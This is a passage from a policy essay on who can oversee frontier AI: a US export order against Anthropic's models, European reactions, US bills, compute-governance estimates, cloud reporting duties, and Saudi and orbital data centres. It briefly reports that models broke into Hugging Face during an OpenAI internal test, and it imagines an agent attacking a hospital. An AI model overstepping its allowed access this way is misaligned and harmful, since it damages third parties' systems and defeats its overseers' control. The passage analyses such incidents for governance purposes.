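Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who agree on little else, demanded more European independence in AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making it normal for governments to cut off foreign services.

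Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it (Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026)). On 3 June, before the shutdown, the Commission published a package of measures on cloud computing, chips and AI. Even if the package succeeds, building data centres and training competitive models will take years.

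The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks it may have been a response to a real cybersecurity concern, whether proportionate or not. The facts mostly support him, since the order applied to every foreign country and Americans lost access too. But a European hospital that loses a model has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to harm it, and the decision to restore Mythos to American organisations first gave Europeans a reason to expect worse treatment next time.

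Some companies have looked for models that nobody can switch off. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites a Financial Times report that more European firms are using Chinese models with published weights. It gives the example of Siemens, which is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A company that has downloaded the weights can run them on its own machines whatever the American or Chinese government decides, though China might restrict the release of future models. Low prices are another reason for the change, so the June order doesn't explain all of it.

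A government that uses its control over a remotely served model too freely may push customers towards models that no government controls in this way, which could leave safety regulators worse off. Anthropic can change Fable's safeguards everywhere within days, but nobody can do that for private copies of Qwen or DeepSeek's R1.

### What the home state's power can do for safety

The June order shows how much faster a home state can act than anyone else. The European Commission took two years to fine X, and the AI Office was still assessing replies about the July intrusions in December. Commerce sent one letter and had two models offline the same evening, on servers in countries where it had no authority of its own. A regulator would want this sort of speed if a model began helping attackers break into hospitals.

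It also obtained cooperation that foreign regulators struggle to get. Anthropic promised to give designated American agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help with the testing, notify the government quickly of serious ways around the safeguards, and share the fixes for independent testing. The EU AI Act requires similar evaluation access and incident reports, but Anthropic's commitments are voluntary, though made under pressure.

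The order's own effect on safety is less clear. Anthropic tested other models on the single exploit in Amazon's report and says all of them could produce it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, an attacker lost very little during those eighteen days. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. Kessler said only that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The new classifier closed the gap Amazon found, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

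An export control is also poorly suited to some of the most important dangers. It restricts foreigners' access, so an American company could keep testing a dangerous model with American staff. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during one of OpenAI's internal tests, and a ban on foreign users would not have stopped them. The June order might even have slowed the repair of Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use Fable without a licence until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June.

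More broadly, other countries depend on American decisions about which risks are acceptable. Suppose French officials discover that a model helps people attack water systems in France, but Washington considers the risk acceptable. France can ask for help, but export law directs the Commerce Secretary to consider American national security and foreign policy. France also has no right to see the results of American tests. Washington can also withdraw a model against other countries' wishes, as it did with one that European defenders wanted to keep.

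Companies sometimes voluntarily give foreign testers access. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But such access also depends on the American government allowing it, since the June letter would have required an American licence for a foreign tester's access.

Even Americans could not tell what standard the government had applied. *Just Security* notes speculation that Commerce singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On the day some organisations got Mythos back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary. But in July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" against those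 that did not cooperate.

### The bills in Congress

Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Several bills would do something similar, but none had become law by early December 2026. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident.

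Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes three larger proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
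- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

People abroad would get some protection from any of these controls, because companies serve much the same models everywhere. If the American government blocked a model's release, people in France would not get it either. But an American regulator would have little reason to check whether a chatbot's safeguards work as well in Arabic as in English, or whether its advice about medicines is right for French patients.

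The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter more to foreigners, since a French hospital might want to sue the developer of an agent that broke into its network. Its chances would depend heavily on the final wording, because American courts still presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise. Microsoft won its case about the emails in Dublin on that presumption.

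## Data centres as a basis for oversight

A government that cannot get a foreign provider to respond could instead regulate the data centres where models run, an approach researchers call compute governance. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that computers must be physically located somewhere, and that jurisdiction over its own territory is the most enforceable kind a state has, however small the state.

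The case for overseeing AI through data centres depends on four assumptions: frontier AI needs large facilities that are hard to hide, a state can control what happens in facilities on its soil, data centre operators can observe and stop their customers' work, and that work can't easily move elsewhere. These assumptions are reasonable for training, though each has gaps. They are much weaker for inference, because running a model takes far less equipment than training one.

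### 29,000 chips or eight

Several laws and proposals apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a training run of that size takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wants to finish in that time needs

(2.5 × 10^11) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

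Suppose the finished model has one trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The weights then need about 1 terabyte (TB) of memory. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes (GB) each has

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB,

so the whole model fits in one server, with about 500 GB left for the conversations it is handling.

The table assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, and rents for $2 an hour.

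| | Training run | One running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | 8 |
| Power | About 40 MW, enough for a small city | About 11 kW, like a home charger for an electric car |
| Rent | About $140 million for 100 days | $384 a day |

A popular chatbot needs thousands of such servers because it has millions of users, so a large provider's inference also fills big buildings. But someone who wants a model's help breaking into a hospital's network may need only one copy. The chips from that training run could hold about 3,600 copies.

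Lower compute thresholds cover more models, but they also require a regulator to find smaller facilities. Training a model to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes 2,900 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw about 4 MW and would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 was built on, with 2,048 chips in less than two months, according to its technical report.

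Developers can also replace some training with inference. A model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason for longer before replying. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 with enough extra computation at the time of use. A 10^24 training run needs 290 chips for 100 days. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, identify three other ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model.

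### What is visible from outside

The largest data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and estimates their power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help verify future international agreements, since governments can't rely only on what companies publish.

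Epoch AI's database, which now lists 99 sites, does not cover more than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the missing computing power may be in smaller or less publicised buildings that nobody is trying to hide. The listed sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, so a 40 MW facility would be among the smallest.

A satellite also shows the building but not the work inside. Under the same assumptions, a 1,000 MW site holds about 700,000 chips and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about four days. Officials could watch the site for years without knowing that the run had taken place. They would need the operator's records to find out.

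Chips can also disappear through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, enough for more than twenty of the 29,000-chip training runs at once. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud.

Regulators cannot identify a single eight-chip server from satellite images or building permits. Its electricity bill would not give it away either, because it is similar to a small workshop's.

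### Which countries have the chips

In 2024, Lehdonvirta and colleagues published the first attempt to map AI chips in public clouds. They used the websites and customer menus of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every cloud region, such as Amazon's in Frankfurt, as of October 2023. For each region they recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent, and they interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

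They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in the rest of the world. The researchers then divided countries into three groups by their best chip:

- "Compute North": 17 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, had chips suitable for training large models, namely Nvidia's A100 from 2020 or its H100 from 2023.
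- "Compute South": 13 countries had only the V100, from 2017, which was better suited to inference.
- "Compute Desert": all other countries had no AI chips in these companies' clouds.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that countries with data centres suited to training AI (the "Compute North") could require an audit of algorithms and data before training starts, which would affect which systems reach the world market. Countries whose data centres are better suited to running trained systems (the "Compute South") could decide which systems run locally. Rich countries with neither (part of the "Compute Desert") might use diplomacy or build their own data centres, but poor ones have few prospects of influencing AI in this way.

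Even then, the southern countries had little power. Switzerland, for example, could have banned a model from Swiss servers, but Swiss users would have received the same answers from servers in Germany. The chips were also poor by current standards. A server with eight V100s has at most 256 GB of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least four such servers.

The census also counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counted the same as one with tens of thousands. None of the experts could or would say how many chips each region had, because cloud companies keep this secret. The researchers left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's.

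The distribution of AI chips has changed since 2023, when the UAE had three cloud regions but no AI chips in them. OpenAI now offers inference there. The same researchers later repeated the count with three European cloud companies added. They found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Twenty-four countries had chips for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any of these regions, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The first count had also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the two counts may not have used the same list of chips.

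Estimates of how much hardware each country has show a much more lopsided distribution. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth.

### Territory, company and chip maker

Hosting a data centre is only one way to have power over it. In *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*, a podcast episode about this research, Ranjan and Hawkins (2025) discuss three levels of control: where the data centres are, who owns them, and who makes their chips. Each gives a government a different kind of power.

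The government of the territory can send inspectors, impound servers or cut off the electricity, but only at sites within its borders.

The government of a cloud company's home country can give orders to the company's head office about its data centres anywhere in the world. American prosecutors tried to do this when they demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin.

The government of the chip maker's country can refuse to license exports, which can prevent a data centre from opening or expanding. Chips that are already installed keep working, however, so even a complete ban on sales to a country would affect inference there only slowly.

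On the strictest view the researchers discuss, a country is sovereign only if the data centres are on its territory and domestic companies operate them. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met this standard. The researchers didn't count smaller local cloud companies, which they acknowledge may matter in their home markets.

Combining the first two levels shows roughly what different states could do, if they passed the necessary laws:

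| Position | Examples | Power over training | Power over inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts many training chips and is home to large operators | United States, China | Inspect or stop a run at home, and give its operators orders about runs abroad | Stop copies at home, and order its operators to stop copies abroad |
| Hosts training chips, mostly in foreign companies' clouds | Japan, Britain | Inspect or stop a run at home | Stop local copies |
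| Hosts only inference chips | Thailand and Turkey in 2023 | None | Stop local copies |
| Hosts no AI chips in large public clouds | Most countries | None | None |

France belongs in the second row, even though it has a sizeable cloud company, OVHcloud. France could inspect a training run near Paris, but the San Francisco company from the earlier examples does not need to train there.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

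Richardson and colleagues examined the second level, the nationality of the operator, in a study presented at a 2026 conference. They searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity's AI search tool and then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had collected 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth a total of $360 billion. They used the money invested as a rough measure of computing capacity because most projects have no published chip count.

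| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The rest of the projects had operators from other foreign countries and accounted for very little of the value. American companies ran few projects, but these included many of the expensive ones. American companies were the only identified operators from either the US or China in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only such operators in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh.

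Richardson and colleagues combined these figures with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-operated share of the rest gives

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76,

so the United States could have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, or 80% if one uses the figure for AI projects.

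The researchers call this a rough first estimate. The biggest uncertainty is the 36% of value without an identified operator, all of which the calculation treats as non-American. If American companies operated all of it, the total would rise to about 93%. But the dataset includes too few Chinese projects, because China publishes little about them, and this inflates the American share.

Epoch AI's newer figures allow another rough check. If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States, 10% is in China with no American operators, and American companies operate 56% of the remaining 18%, then about 82% is either in the United States or operated by American companies elsewhere. The location figures are recent, but the 56% comes from 2024.

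The study is discouraging for governments outside the United States that subsidise local data centres to gain control over AI. If an American company operates the site, the US government also has a claim over it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some countries may reasonably accept this in return for a better data centre. About 12% of all projects had been delayed, cancelled or otherwise seriously set back, compared with 36% of those in Russia.

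The study also names India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa as places with large investments and no identified American or Chinese operator. These governments may have more control over their data centres than most. But every AI project that gave details of its chips used American designs, so they would still depend on the United States for replacements.

Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries before using US data-centre operators to enforce rules abroad. The June order to Anthropic showed that it may not always do so, though that order went to the models' developer, not a data-centre operator.

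### How easily the work can move

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that computing cannot be moved freely, because a new location needs enough power, cooling and reliable connections. This is certainly true of the buildings. Even at the current pace of construction, the largest sites take more than a year to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI.

A developer can avoid a rule about training by renting a data centre somewhere else. A 40 MW training run would use about 0.2% of the 20.4 GW at the sites on Epoch AI's list, though most of that capacity already has users. Training also doesn't have to happen near customers. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers in other countries could usually send their training work to American data centres with no significant loss of performance.

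If the Netherlands required an audit before every large training run, a developer could train in Texas and serve the finished model to Dutch users. The Dutch rule would be hard to avoid only if the countries with most of the chips had similar rules. The United States could probably enforce a training rule on its own, because other countries have too little capacity to take over all the work quickly.

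A developer could even move a training run elsewhere partway through. The saved state for a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 TB, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about three hours. The developer would then need 29,000 free chips at the other end, and getting them could take months. The developer could also split the work among several sites, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra in 2023. Four sites of 7,250 chips each would be harder to notice than one of 29,000, although a fast enough connection between them is expensive.

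Inference has no such obstacle. The 1 TB of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits, and a connection of 10 gigabits (10^10 bits) per second can send it in

(8 × 10^12) ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Usually nobody has to send anything, because routing software can pick another data centre that already has a copy. If it is farther away, someone planning a cyberattack won't mind waiting an extra tenth of a second.

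Seizing chips does much more damage during training than when the chips are serving a model. If Swiss police impounded the chips in the middle of a training run, the developer could lose weeks of work and would have to find a replacement for the whole site.

### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore learn about a large share of AI work from five companies, most of which have offices and property in many countries.

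Some data centre operators would be reporting on themselves. Google and Meta develop their own models on their own chips, so there is no independent operator to consult. Amazon is separate from Anthropic but has invested in it, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

A cloud company will almost certainly notice a customer who trains a large model. The customer rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips, uses them heavily for months and spends about $140 million. The company might not be able to tell from this alone whether the customer is training a language model or running a huge scientific simulation. But very few customers spend that much, and the company can ask them what they are doing.

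How much a cloud company can see of inference depends on what the customer rents. If the company runs the model as a service, as Amazon does with Claude, it may be technically able to screen the questions. If a customer rents an empty server and installs DeepSeek's R1, the company sees encrypted traffic and eight chips in use. It can switch the server off in either case, but to decide whether it should, it would have to know what people are asking the model. A customer with a copy of the weights could also open an account with another company the same afternoon.

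### Duties for cloud companies

Ansari summarises a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud companies to take on four regulatory roles: protecting models and data, keeping records, verifying developers' claims about their use of computing power, and enforcing the rules. Governments could begin with three duties, which differ considerably in how much work they require from a company.

Registration is the simplest measure. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. Officials can use a register to find out whom to call, though it doesn't make any model safer by itself. It would also have supplied the chip numbers that none of the ten experts could or would give.

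A law could also require cloud companies to report any customer who uses more than 7 million chip-hours in a year, which is roughly enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The companies could take the number from their billing systems without looking at the customer's code or data. An American proposal of January 2024 would similarly have required them to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs.

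Such a rule would produce many reports about harmless work. A company that keeps 1,000 chips running all year to answer customer-service questions uses 8.8 million chip-hours, so the regulator would hear about it. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model to help with cyberattacks might use a few thousand chip-hours and would not be reported.

A customer could also avoid being reported by dividing a training run among several cloud companies or accounts. The usual proposal is for the companies to verify customers' identities and send their reports to one regulator, which can add them up. That would work reasonably well within one country, but if the accounts were in five countries, the governments would have to share commercially sensitive information.

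The strongest duty is to suspend a customer when a regulator orders it. Cloud companies already suspend customers who don't pay. Suspension could be very effective against a training run, because the customer would need months to find as many chips elsewhere. For inference, it would be most useful in an emergency, for example if an agent were attacking a hospital from rented servers and the operator could identify those servers. But suspending a whole company because of one agent could shut down services for those of its customers who had nothing to do with the attack. A law would need to limit how long an emergency suspension could last and give the suspended customer a quick way to appeal.

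### Counting inference

Developers can get better results from a model by using more computing power for inference, so some researchers want thresholds to include it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) discusses two ways to do this. A law could count all the computing power used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model. Or cloud companies could track unusually heavy inference and report it when it exceeds the computing power used to train the model by a set amount, unless the customer is authorised or trusted.

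A threshold based on a model's total use over time would mostly measure popularity. A modest model that answers homework questions for a hundred million pupils could pass it within a year or two without becoming any more capable, while a more dangerous model with few users stayed below it.

Caputo's reporting rule is better aimed, because it looks for someone outside the trusted group who is spending an extraordinary amount on inference. A customer who did that might be trying to get a model to solve a problem that is normally beyond it, such as designing a weapon. But the level would be very high. Our eight-chip server performs 3.2 × 10^15 useful operations per second at the same rate as before. To match the computing power used to train a 10^26-operation model, it would need

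10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 3.1 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 990 years. A customer with 1,000 such servers would need about a year. A regulator could choose a much lower threshold, but would then receive reports about a great many ordinary businesses.

Caputo acknowledges that the rule might fail if dangerous uses don't need enough computing power to stand out from safe ones. He also considers it more intrusive than rules on training, because someone has to find out what the computing power was for. Ansari similarly says that checking individual questions exposes much more about people than checking a training run does.

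Data centres could address the privacy objection by reporting only summary information, such as the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours used. Officials would ask for more only if they had a specific reason, perhaps with a court's approval. This would protect users fairly well but leave the regulator with very little evidence of harm, because a chatbot giving recipes and one giving instructions for an attack can use the same amount of computing power.

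The hardest objection to answer is that reporting rules for cloud companies would push risky users onto their own hardware. If cloud companies had to report everyone who ran R1, people with something to hide could buy a server. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control through cloud companies partly obsolete, and Gomes, who warns that restricting such models without rules for hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Supporters can reply that the most capable models still run only on servers that their providers or large cloud companies control, so rules for those companies would cover the greatest dangers for as long as those models keep their lead over open-weight ones. But the providers of those models can already see how customers use them, and a regulator with power over a provider could ask it directly. Cloud companies' reports would add most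 where the provider refuses to cooperate or lies.

### Saudi Arabia and foreign law

The argument so far depends on a country wanting its own law to apply to the data centres on its territory. But in April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern some data centres in the country.

The draft extends the idea of a data embassy. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to store copies of important government databases there, so that the Estonian state could keep working if someone attacked its computers at home. Luxembourg promised to treat the premises much like an embassy, which its officials may not enter without permission.

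Saudi Arabia proposes something similar on a commercial scale. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, or agree with Saudi Arabia that the foreign country's law would apply to a data centre run by a company. Cloud companies could also host foreign customers' data under the law of a country that the Saudi government had approved. Saudi Arabia presumably hopes to attract customers who want its cheap energy but are worried about being subject to its courts.

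Oversight through hosting could weaken if the state with physical power over the servers promises not to use that power. Providers might choose to place their servers under the least demanding country's law, as shipowners choose where to register their ships. One building could contain servers under French, Indian and American law, so an inspector would need to know whose data was on which machine before asking questions.

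An agreement with Saudi Arabia could also help regulators, because it could supply the consent that a state needs to enforce its law there. If France negotiated a right of inspection, French officials might be able to enter a data centre near Riyadh and examine the model running there, which they can't do in California. The agreement would have to grant this right explicitly, since the draft mainly covers who controls data, not the testing of AI models. France would also have to trust Saudi Arabia to keep its word, because Saudi police could still enter the building or turn off its electricity, and France could do little except protest.

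### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space has no host country. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip and used it to run a small language model. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Sunlight is plentiful in orbit and there are no local residents to object, but chips are harder to cool in a vacuum and almost impossible to repair.

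Inference is likely to move into orbit well before frontier training does, because it can run on far fewer chips. The largest communications satellites generate about 20 kW, which is enough to power the eight-chip server if engineers could get rid of the heat. The 29,000-chip training run would need about 2,000 such satellites, with connections fast enough for them to work as one machine.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. If the San Francisco company runs its model on an American satellite, American law applies, and a court can order the operator to switch the chips off by radio. Inspectors can't visit, so they would have to rely on data that the operator sends down.

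A company could try to register its satellites in a country with looser rules. Its choice is limited, because only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. But a satellite often has more than one launching state, and those states can agree which one registers it. An American company would remain subject to American law wherever it registered its satellites.

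France would have no server to impound and no host government to ask for help. It could refuse to license a ground station on French territory or the radio frequencies used to reach French customers. But the operator could then relay the answers between satellites, bring them down in another country and send them to Lyon by cable.
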